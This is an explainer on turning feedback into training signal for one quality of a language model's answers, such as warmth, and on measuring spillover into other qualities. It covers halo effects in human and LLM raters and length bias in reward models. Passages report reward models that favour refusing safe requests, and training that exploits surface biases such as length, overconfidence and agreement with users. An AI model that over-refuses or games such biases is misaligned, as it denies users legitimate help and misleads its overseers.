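# Aligning a language model's outputs one dimension at a time: from feedback to training signal, and how to check for spillover

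## What does it mean to align a model's outputs along one dimension?

Aligning a language model's outputs along one dimension means training the model to change a single named quality of its answers, such as accuracy, warmth or brevity, in the direction that people's feedback indicates. For example, a company might learn from users that its chatbot's answers are correct but cold, and want to make them warmer. Keeping the answers correct while making them warmer is harder than only making them warmer, because the same parameters produce everything the model writes. Training for warmth can therefore change other qualities too, or affect conversations where nobody wanted the change.

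### How training changes a model

A language model is a probability distribution over responses. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), draws one, and repeats until the response ends. The probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

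Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model asked the same question many times gives different answers, some more often than others. Fine-tuning, the further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text, shifts the probabilities of these answers. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, an answer can become more likely only if others become less likely.

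The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good responses and raise the probability of those responses by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of France. Before this training, the model may continue with more questions about capitals; afterward, it answers that the capital is Paris. But imitation only gives the model responses to copy, without showing which of two imperfect answers is better or what to avoid.

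Comparisons supply that information. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks one, and developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores responses. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

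If two responses have equal scores, people are predicted to prefer either one with equal probability. If the scores differ by 1, the higher-scored response has a 73% chance of being preferred, and if they differ by 2, it has an 88% chance. Training fits the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over pairs in which people preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself.

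Reinforcement learning then uses the reward model. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts $\theta$ to make high-scoring responses more likely. The standard objective subtracts a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the model's output distribution moves away from that of the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

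The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for having one: it keeps the model near the kinds of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers. The objective also has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

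where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words, the best policy is the starting model with each response reweighted by its reward. If one response scores $\beta$ more than another, its odds against the other rise by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7.

The recipe of demonstrations, reward model and reinforcement learning became standard after Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). They used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Lambert describes leading models of 2026 as the product of many rounds of training, and several laboratories now train separate specialist models before distilling them into one. Those rounds still use the same basic methods.

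Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the exact solution above to express the reward through the policy itself, as $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, where only differences count. What remains is a loss that developers can minimise directly on preference pairs:

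$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

Here $h_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is how much training has raised the log-probability of response $y$. Each step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with larger steps for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

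Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, keeps the reward but simplifies the reinforcement learning. PPO needs an extra model to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead samples a group of $G$ responses to one prompt and compares them with each other. The advantage of a response is how much better it scored than the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

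If four responses earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the first has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)\right] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}$$

where $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The formula makes tokens from above-average responses more likely and tokens from below-average ones less likely, and the clipping removes the incentive to move any token's probability very far in one update. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 and a KL coefficient of 0.04. Some later work drops the KL term altogether, as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does.

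### The score vector

In these formulas a reward is one number and a preference is one choice. A response has many qualities. Call a *dimension* any named quality on which someone can score a response separately, and call the list of those scores the *score vector*:

$$s(x,y) = \big(s_1(x,y), \dots, s_k(x,y)\big)$$

A simple formula can compute some entries. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) describes texts by reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, each calculated by a fixed rule and rescaled from 0 to 1. Warmth has no agreed formula, so somebody has to judge it.

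The rest of the discussion uses one small example. A user writes that they left cooked rice on the counter overnight, asks whether it is still safe to eat, and adds that they feel silly for asking. Suppose the model has exactly four possible responses and gives each with probability 1/4. A score of 1 means the response has the quality, and a score of 0 means it doesn't.

| Response | Content | Warmth | Accuracy | Brevity |
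|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One kind line, telling the user wrongly that the rice is fine | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | A kind, long explanation of why to throw the rice away | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | "No. Throw it away." | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | A long, dry explanation of why to throw the rice away | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model's average scores are 0.5 for warmth, 0.75 for accuracy and 0.5 for brevity.

Suppose that a rater compares A with D and prefers A. The rater may have wanted a warm answer, a short one, or both, and either missed the mistake or thought it minor. The training data records only that A beat D. Whatever the reason, the Bradley-Terry loss raises A's score relative to D's, and the reward model can learn the reason only from patterns across other comparisons. A preference for B over D would be easier to interpret because those two differ only in warmth in this table, but real pairs seldom differ in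 just one quality.

Ouyang and colleagues collected more detailed feedback than they used to train their reward model. Labellers scored each response's overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it made up facts or gave harmful advice, but the reward model learned only from overall rankings. Labellers also prioritised helpfulness to the user while the team collected training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. A labeller could therefore have ranked the same two responses in opposite orders in training and evaluation without changing their mind about either response.

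Scoring each dimension separately does not remove the problem if developers then combine the scores, a step called scalarisation. Adding up the rows of the table with equal weights gives A, B and C a score of 2 each, although A could make the user ill. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how developers build training data, argues that a single reward of this kind hides trade-offs that depend on context and favours whichever qualities are easiest to improve.

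### What counts as consistent with the feedback

Even with a reliable score for a single dimension, "the outputs now agree with the feedback" can mean at least three things, and a model can satisfy one of them without satisfying another.

Aligning a model's outputs along one dimension can mean raising their average score on it. On this reading, feedback in favour of warmth succeeds if the model's average warmth rises above 0.5. This is exactly the objective of reward maximisation. More warmth always counts as better, so only the KL penalty or the end of training limits the increase.

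Often people want a quality at a certain level, not as much of it as possible. Someone who asks for a slightly more formal letter does not want one as formal as a legal notice. Chang and colleagues represent the request as a point in the same space as the output's score vector and measure the distance between the two, so too much of a quality counts as an error just as too little does. If a user wants warmth of 0.6, a response at 1.0 misses by as much as one at 0.2, even though the first would do very well on a metric that averages warmth scores. For qualities the user did not mention, the target is the original text's own score, so unrequested changes can be measured too.

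*The right behaviour within scope.* Much ordinary feedback is meant to apply only to certain prompts, which make up its scope. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who wants no emojis in emails to their boss. On this reading, alignment succeeds if the model follows the feedback inside the scope and behaves as it did before outside it. Prompts near the boundary are difficult. If the feedback asks the model to answer specific Python coding questions with code only, a request for a queue class in Python is in scope and a question about the Haitian revolution is plainly outside. A question about whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing is also outside, but a model could easily treat it as in scope because it shares vocabulary with the feedback.

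The rice example shows how the readings differ. Suppose the feedback was "be kinder when the user is worried or embarrassed". A model that opens every response with sympathy, even when the user just wants a unit conversion, has become warmer on average but has misapplied the feedback.

### Two kinds of spillover

The *target dimension* is the one that a round of training is meant to change, and every other dimension is *off-target*. *Spillover* is any change that training on the target dimension causes beyond what the feedback was meant to change.

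Spillover can appear in the other entries of the score vector, on the same prompts. If training for warmth shifts probability in the table from C and D towards A and B, average accuracy falls, although no one gave any feedback against accuracy. Chang and colleagues call such changes side effects. Spillover can also appear on prompts outside the scope, as with the sympathetic unit conversion. Stephan and colleagues call this overgeneralisation, and they reduce it by adding training examples that hold the model's behaviour steady where the feedback does not apply. To detect both the lost accuracy and the misplaced sympathy, an evaluation has to score dimensions other than warmth and include prompts from users who are not upset.

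Ouyang and colleagues reported an early case of spillover in 2022. Reinforcement learning on human preferences made their model worse than GPT-3 on some public tests of reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, an effect they called an "alignment tax". Mixing in updates on the original pretraining text reversed much of the decline. Later work suggests that spillover can persist even when the reward penalizes it. Chang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, to reduce the total distance between request and output, so unwanted changes in formality or reading difficulty directly lowered its reward. The total error fell, but side effects remained. The experiment covered only one small model and two stylistic dimensions, so it is weak evidence about how large the problem is elsewhere.

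Spillover can also be welcome. More than 96% of the InstructGPT training data was in English, yet the model sometimes followed instructions in other languages. Developers can't collect ratings for every prompt, so they rely on feedback to change the model's responses to prompts that no rater saw. They want it to change the responses to some of those prompts but not others.

### Who chooses the dimensions, and who defines them

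So far the list of dimensions has been given, but someone has to write it. In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) argue that "alignment" is a placeholder that nearly everyone can endorse because it has no fixed content, and that its content comes from two decisions made when a team collects data.

A team first decides which qualities count. It can ask raters a broad question, such as which answer is better, or ask about specific traits, such as honesty and harmlessness. Responses to a broad question can reflect qualities the designers never thought of, but they don't record the reason for each choice, as in the comparison of A with D, and raters may go by something superficial such as length. Asking about specific traits records the reason but may neglect qualities that aren't on the list.

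The second decision is who defines each quality. The team can write detailed guidelines and treat disagreement between raters as noise, which Kirk and colleagues call a prescriptive approach. In a descriptive approach, raters use their own understanding, and their disagreement may be what the team wants to study. Naming a quality does not determine who defines it. Google's guidelines for its LaMDA chatbot defined safety in detail, following the company's own principles, whereas Anthropic's early work on helpful and harmless assistants mostly let crowdworkers decide what both words meant.

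The choice matters a good deal for warmth. One rater may find "No. Throw it away." curt, while another may find it considerate towards a worried person who needs a quick answer. If the guidelines define warmth as acknowledging the user's feelings, training will produce more acknowledgement of feelings, which some users will find warm and others tiresome. Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT as aligned to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their roughly 40 contractors and the researchers who instructed them, and not to human values in general. Even these contractors, who had been screened, agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons.

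Some dimensions need more care than others. Kirk and colleagues quote an eighteenth-century Polish dictionary that defined a horse by saying that everyone can see what one is. Length is obvious in the same way, but harmlessness isn't. Two people who count the words in response B will get the same number, but they may score its warmth differently. The training methods above will treat word counts and warmth scores the same way.

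## How does feedback on one dimension become a score, and does the score measure only that dimension?

People can give feedback on a response's warmth in several forms, and the form limits how much a reward model can learn about warmth in particular.

### Forms of feedback

A rater who has read the four answers about the leftover rice could record an opinion in any of these ways:

| Form | Example | What it leaves open |
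|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Thumbs up for B | Which quality earned it |
| Comparison on one quality | B is warmer than D | How much warmer |
| Rating per attribute | B gets 4 out of 4 for warmth and 1 for brevity | Whether another rater means the same by 4 |
| Marked span | The sentence in A that calls the rice safe is wrong | Qualities of the response as a whole |
| Checklist item | "Does the response acknowledge the user's embarrassment?" Yes for B | Anything not on the list |
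| Written comment | "B is kind but too long" | How to turn the comment into a number |

A thumbs up or down takes a user one click, so companies can gather many of them, but each merges every quality into one signal, as an overall preference does. Asking which of two responses is warmer limits the judgement to one quality. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, for example, separates comparisons about helpfulness from comparisons about harmlessness. Comparisons take much more work as the number of responses grows, because comparing every pair among ten responses takes 45 judgements, while rating them takes ten. Annotators can also mark the spans where a problem lies, and Fine-Grained RLHF, a 2023 method, rewards those parts of a response separately. Written comments can hold the most information, but someone has to convert them into training data.

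Checklists replace one broad judgement with several narrow ones. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, gave crowdworkers ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response repeats itself or contains a factual error. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, raters reached 0.94 on whether a response refused the request but only 0.64 on factual errors, which take far more effort to check. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that grades answers against checklists, requires each item to be clear, test exactly one thing, be measurable and be independent of the other items. A careful writer can meet the first three requirements, but independence also depends on whoever applies the checklist.

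### HelpSteer: five ratings for each response

NVIDIA built its HelpSteer datasets of attribute ratings for SteerLM, a method that lets users request a level of each attribute. For the first dataset, described in *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), about 200 people in the United States rated 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes. Helpfulness is the overall judgement. Correctness means including all the relevant facts without errors, and coherence means consistency and clarity. Complexity is intellectual depth, from what anyone could write to what only an expert could, and verbosity is the amount of detail.

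These definitions already overlap. The answer "No. Throw it away." contains no error, but a rater could mark it down on correctness for leaving out the reason, and the same omission lowers its verbosity score.

In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) used stronger models to write the responses and had at least three raters score each one. They measured the raters' agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one.

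| Attribute | Agreement, first round | Agreement, final data | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.79 | – | – |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.06 |

Agreement rose partly because the team clarified how the guidelines applied to difficult cases. The team also kept only the three raters who agreed most on each response and dropped responses whose helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. In all, it discarded about half of the annotations. Agreement on coherence was low partly because the average response scored 3.64 out of 4, which left little real variation for raters to agree about.

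High correlations between attributes don't show whether raters scored each attribute separately. In HelpSteer, the other four attributes together explain 73% of the variation in helpfulness. In HelpSteer2, correctness alone has a correlation of 0.94 with helpfulness, which corresponds to 89% of the variation. Wang and colleagues suggest that once nearly every response is coherent, getting the facts right decides whether it helps. That is plausible, but raters who liked a response may also have scored its correctness generously. Either explanation would produce a high correlation.

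### A reward model with one output per attribute

To learn from such ratings, developers take a language model and replace its last layer, which normally predicts the next token, with one that predicts scores. The model reads the prompt and response and produces a list of $d$ numbers, $f_\theta(x,y)$, at the final token. A matrix $W$ with one column per attribute turns that list into $k$ predicted scores, and training minimises the squared distance between the predictions and the ratings:

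$$\min_{\theta, W}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\| W^\top f_\theta(x,y) - s(x,y) \big\|^2$$

If the model predicts 3.1 for warmth and 2.0 for accuracy, and the raters gave 4 and 2, the loss for that response is $0.9^2 + 0^2 = 0.81$.

This regression keeps information that the Bradley-Terry loss discards. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) points out that converting ratings to preferences makes a pair of responses rated 1 and 5 look the same as a pair rated 2 and 3. Regression scores also share one scale across prompts, whereas a response with a Bradley-Terry score of 4 on one prompt may not be better than a response with a score of 2 on another.

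Wang, Xiong and colleagues built ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 outputs, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, drawn from eight datasets. They kept the language model's parameters fixed and trained only $W$. Ranking responses requires a single number, so they added a small network that sets the weight of each output based on the prompt. Safety can then count for more when a prompt could lead to a dangerous answer and for less when a user asks for help with mathematics. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models score the better of two responses higher, ArmoRM reached 89.0% in 2024, compared with 83.6% for a Bradley-Terry model of the same size.

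Even when each dimension has its own output, the score can reflect other qualities. The prediction that minimises squared error is the average rating people would give, so it includes the effect of anything that influences their ratings. Suppose raters asked about warmth unwittingly add 0.3 points when an answer is accurate. A perfectly trained warmth output will then score the curt but accurate response C at 0.3 instead of 0, and B at 1.3 instead of 1. Training a chatbot on that output would slightly reward accuracy as well as warmth. This is harmless here, but it would matter more if raters added points for length or confidence.

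### Halo effects in human ratings

A rater's impression of one quality affects the scores they give for others. Psychologists have documented this halo effect since at least 1920, and Hosking and colleagues found several signs of it in people rating language models.

The researchers had two groups score the overall quality of the same outputs from 1 to 5. One group also checked each output against a list of errors, which the other group never saw. For almost every type of error, the checklist group's overall scores correlated more strongly with the marked errors than the other group's scores did. The researchers conclude that the checklist primed its users, so that putting one question on a form changes the answers to another. Some of the difference may simply arise because the checklist group marked the errors, and people's overall scores naturally fit their own marks better than somebody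 else's.

Hosking and colleagues avoided that problem with a different test. They showed raters some responses that a model had written for another prompt. These responses were irrelevant, but no more likely than others to contain false statements or contradict themselves. The instructions explained that correct but irrelevant information should pass on factuality. Raters still marked these responses down for factual errors and contradictions. They seem to have decided that a response was bad and then found other faults with it.

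The most worrying result concerns tone. The researchers told models to answer cautiously, normally or assertively, and hid those instructions from the raters. They also checked a sample of the responses themselves.

| Tone | Responses with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

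The crowdworkers got the order backwards and missed most of the errors in assertive answers, though the exact percentages are uncertain because the sample had only about 60 responses for each tone. A reward model that learned factuality from these crowdworkers would give higher scores to confident mistakes. The weakness lies in the raters, although newer models do make fewer errors than the 2023 models in the experiment.

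### Halo effects in LLM judges

An LLM judge, a language model prompted to score responses, costs less than a person and can apply the same instructions thousands of times. It can also show a strong halo effect. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024), GPT-4 scored news summaries on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, all in one reply. Its scores for coherence and consistency had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts scoring the same summaries.

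The cause is probably that a language model generates each score based on all the text before it, including the scores already given, so the first score anchors the rest. When the researchers moved coherence from first to last in the list, GPT-3.5's agreement with experts on coherence fell from 0.400 to 0.368.

These models are long out of date, but the obvious remedy, asking about one quality at a time, is now common. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does this for its main results because both people and models show halo effects. The evidence that it works is mixed. *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (Li and Chaturvedi, 2026) compared separate and joint scoring with three newer judges. Joint scoring mixed the dimensions more than separate scoring did for Qwen3-32B, slightly more for Llama 3.3 70B and slightly less for Gemma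 3 27B. Telling the judges to ignore other qualities made almost no difference on average.

Correlations like Stureborg's are also an imperfect measure of halo, because good essays and summaries tend to be good in several ways at once. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) uses a statistical model to try to remove this shared quality from essay scores, then measures the remaining correlation. Across twelve LLM judges, that correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. For trained human raters, it was close to zero on one set of essays and up to 0.26 on another. But when the researchers fitted the model to people and LLM judges together, the correlations for the same human raters were between 0.36 and 0.59. The absolute figures depend heavily on the method, so they aren't comparable across studies.

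### CorrGap: testing a judge where qualities diverge

Li and Chaturvedi take a different approach to separating real correlation from halo. If other qualities influence a judge's score for warmth, the judge should do worst on responses whose warmth differs most from their other qualities. Response C is a good test case, since it is accurate and short but not warm. Their measure, CorrGap, compares a judge's performance on such responses with its performance on responses whose qualities go together:

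1. Collect texts that people have scored on several dimensions, and choose one as the target, $i$.
2. Convert each human score to a percentile, so that a dimension on which nearly every text scores high is comparable with one on which scores vary widely.
3. For each text $t$, calculate how far its percentile on the target is from its average percentile on the other dimensions: $\Delta_t = \big|\,p_{i,t} - \text{mean}_{k \neq i}(p_{k,t})\,\big|$.
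4. Among texts with the same human score on the target, put the half with the largest $\Delta_t$ into a "high" group and the rest into a "low" group. Both groups then have the same mix of good and bad texts.
5. Within each group, calculate the correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores for the target, and take the difference:

$$\text{CorrGap}_i = \big|\,\text{corr}_{\text{low}} - \text{corr}_{\text{high}}\,\big|$$

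If a judge's warmth scores correlate with human scores at 0.55 in the low group and 0.30 in the high group, CorrGap is 0.25. A judge unaffected by other qualities should have a CorrGap near zero.

To check the measure, the researchers applied it to FactScore, which splits a summary into small factual claims and checks each against the article. Fluency and structure should hardly affect its scores, and the gaps were 0.05 to 0.06, which is not statistically significant. When the same language models judged consistency in the usual way, by writing an analysis and then a score, the gaps were 0.12 to 0.22.

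The researchers then tested ten models as judges on news summaries, conversations, stories and summaries of reviews. Every judge had a significant gap on at least one dimension, and nearly all had significant gaps on all four dimensions for news summaries. Wherever the gap was significant, the judge did worse on texts whose qualities diverged, as the halo explanation predicts. GPT-5.4 Mini had the best overall results, with an average gap of 0.15 and a gap of 0.20 on news summaries. Larger models usually agreed more with human scores but did not consistently have smaller gaps, so a judge can become more accurate without separating the dimensions better.

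Two weaknesses make the exact figures uncertain. When the researchers ran their significance test on artificial scores with no halo, its p-values averaged about 0.24. A well-calibrated test would average about 0.5, so this one probably detects halo a little too readily. CorrGap also treats human scores as the truth. Li and Chaturvedi found that human raters agreed about equally in both groups and took this as a sign that halo had little effect on them, but raters who share a halo would also agree. Neither weakness seems large enough to explain the gaps on news summaries.

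Their remedy, DimCheck, edits the judge's written reasoning. In one example, a judge asked about relevance called a summary "somewhat disjointed", which concerns coherence. DimCheck goes through the other dimensions one at a time, uses a language model to delete any evidence that bears on that dimension but not on the target, and then has the judge score the text again with the edited reasoning. Average gaps fell from 0.18 to 0.16 for Llama and from 0.16 to 0.14 for both Gemma and Qwen, with almost no change in accuracy. Most of the dependence remained, which is not very surprising, since the judge still reads the whole text and its structure can affect the score even if the reasoning doesn't mention it.

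FactScore's result suggests that narrow questions give purer scores, but breaking a quality into a checklist does not always help. When Li and Chaturvedi replaced ratings with several yes-or-no questions for each dimension, the gaps shrank on news summaries and grew on conversations, for all three judges. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, warns that each added criterion gives criteria more ways to interfere with each other. Checking a claim against an article is also unusually well defined, whereas a quality like warmth has no reference text to check against.

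### Helpfulness and harmlessness in the same reward model

Even if every comparison concerns only one quality, the reward model may learn something broader or narrower than that quality. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 reward models from small models in the SmolLM2 and GPT-2 families. They used the two halves of HH-RLHF to train some on helpfulness, some on harmlessness and some on both.

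XSTest contains requests that a chatbot should refuse and others that only look dangerous, which it should answer. The table gives the share of cases in which each kind of reward model scored the right response higher.

| Trained on | Requests to refuse | Requests to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 11.5% | 91.4% |
| Harmlessness | 98.7% | 5.8% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% |

The harmlessness models favoured refusing safe questions 94% of the time. Answering a safe question harms nobody, so a score that measured only harmlessness would not consistently favour refusal. The models' score is therefore closer to a measure of refusing than of avoiding harm. The helpfulness models have the opposite fault and mostly reward compliance.

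Tanwar and Atanasova emphasise that models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness did worse than specialists trained on one. Of the cases that at least one specialist got right, the mixed models got only 57% right on helpfulness tests and 62% on harmlessness tests. This comparison overstates the loss. When one specialist nearly always prefers answering and the other nearly always prefers refusing, one of them will be right almost every time, and no single model could be expected to match that. On XSTest, the mixed models are much better than either specialist if it matters both that safe requests are answered and that unsafe ones are refused.

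The researchers also looked inside the models for the cause of the conflict and found that the neurons supporting one quality also reduced the other. A neuron is a unit in the network that outputs a number, its activation, for each input. The researchers selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on helpfulness data, did the same for harmlessness data, and set the selected neurons' activations to zero. In the harmlessness models, this lowered accuracy by 27 points on XSTest requests that should be refused and raised it by 27 points on requests that should be answered. In the helpfulness models, accuracy fell by 21 points on requests that should be answered and rose by 16 points on requests that should be refused.

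The two specialists shared about half of their selected neurons, compared with 30% for a random selection. Switching off these shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Switching off neurons selected for only one quality lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

Shared neurons could be a good sign if both qualities rely on the same understanding of the text. To test this, Tanwar and Anatasova copied activations from each specialist into the mixed model. If the neurons had the same function in both specialists, the two copies should change the mixed model's results in the same direction. They scored agreement as +1 and disagreement as −1. On harmlessness tests the average was −0.50, compared with +0.38 for random neurons, so the specialists tended to push the mixed model in opposite directions. On helpfulness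 tests it was −0.04, compared with +0.09, a very small difference. This is decent evidence of a conflict over refusals in small models. It is still unclear whether reward models hundreds of times larger also store the two qualities in the same neurons.

### Removing length from a quality score

Length is the best-studied contaminant of quality scores, partly because it is easy to measure. Hosking and colleagues found that people prefer longer responses until they become repetitive. Preferred responses in training data therefore tend to be longer, and a reward model can predict many preferences without assessing the content. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict preferences from surface form alone. These models reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public datasets. A judge can therefore agree with people fairly often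 by relying on surface form. This does not show that the raters judged by appearance, because good answers may simply look different from bad ones.

ArmoRM uses its verbosity output to correct the others. From each score $r_i$, Wang, Xiong and colleagues subtract a multiple of the verbosity score:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}, \qquad \text{with } \lambda_i \text{ chosen so that } \text{corr}(r_i', r_{\text{verbose}}) = 0$$

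For ordinary (Pearson) correlation, the right multiple is $\lambda_i = \text{Cov}(r_i, r_{\text{verbose}}) / \text{Var}(r_{\text{verbose}})$. The ArmoRM team used rank correlation instead, but the idea is the same. If $\lambda$ is 0.4, a response that scores 3.2 for helpfulness and 3 for verbosity drops to 2.0, while one that scores 2.9 and 1 drops only to 2.5, so it now ranks higher.

The subtraction assumes that length has no value of its own. If longer answers in the reference data are more helpful because they explain why the rice is dangerous, the correction removes some of that helpfulness from the score. The correction also guarantees zero correlation with length only on the reference data, and reinforcement learning soon produces responses unlike the ones in that data.

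Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, separate length while training the reward model. Their model has two outputs, or heads, $r^Q$ for quality and $r^L$ for length, and uses the sum of the two to predict which response people preferred. A second loss pushes the heads apart:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{length}} = \big|\rho(r^Q, \ell)\big| - \rho(r^L, \ell)$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of tokens in the response and $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation. The loss reaches its minimum, −1, when the length head's output correlates perfectly with length and the quality head's output does not correlate with it at all. Because the length head can account for preferences that come from length, the quality head can learn the rest. The researchers then discard the length head and use only $r^Q$ for reinforcement learning.

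They compared chatbots at equal response lengths because the LLM judge might itself favour long answers. Chatbots trained with the quality head won more often than those trained with an ordinary reward model. Subtracting a penalty for each token during reinforcement learning also helped, but less.

Later work has not solved the problem. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports that its own method has the lowest correlation between length and score of those it compares on one benchmark, but that correlation is still 0.468. *One Bias After Another* (2026) applies a correction to recent reward models whose developers had already tried to remove length bias, and in one of them the correlation rose from 0.37 to 0.44. Other surface features also raise a reward model's score. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists overconfidence and agreement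 with the user among them, and argues that correcting one such bias leads training to exploit the remaining ones more. A score with no correlation with length may therefore still be a poor measure of quality.

### When finer feedback does not help

Separating dimensions is only worthwhile if the separate scores are useful, and they may not be for predicting which outputs people like overall. Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, using about 5,000 generated images that people had rated for overall satisfaction. One reward model learned to predict the overall ratings directly. Others first predicted up to twelve attributes, such as whether an image was distorted, photorealistic or faithful to the objects in the prompt, and then combined those predictions into an overall score.

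The direct model predicted people's ratings better than the attribute model did, even ignoring the effort of collecting the extra scores. When people compared images chosen by the two kinds of model, they preferred the direct model's choice 25.6% of the time and the attribute model's choice 24.9% of the time, and were unsure about the rest. Many of the attribute questions also gave little information. Raters were unsure which image was more disturbing in 83% of cases and which was funnier in 99%. Answering all eight questions about image quality took about 186 seconds, compared with 53 for one overall judgement.

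In a second experiment, Collins and colleagues replaced human ratings with an artificial rule that depended on exactly three attributes. A reward model that learned those three did better than one that learned only the rule's final result. Adding irrelevant attributes gave little further benefit, and leaving out the three relevant ones made performance much worse. Finer feedback helped when the designers knew which attributes determined the result, which they usually don't know for real human preferences.

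A serious limitation of the study is that its attribute scores came from other AI models, not from people, so the first experiment may have failed because those scores were poor. The study also concerned images, and it measured success by how well a reward model predicted overall preference. A developer who wants a chatbot to become warmer without becoming less accurate has a different goal, because an overall score can predict very well which answer people will like without showing whether accuracy has fallen.

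## How do separate scores drive reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning maximises a single number, so a developer with separate scores for warmth, accuracy and brevity has to combine them at some point. The same scores can produce quite different models depending on how the developer combines them.

### A reward model for each kind of error

An early case comes from Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. They trained T5-large, a small model even then, to answer factual questions from supplied passages. Annotators marked three kinds of error in its answers, each over a different length of text:

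- irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, in part of a sentence
- incorrect or unverifiable facts, in a whole sentence
- missing information, in the whole response

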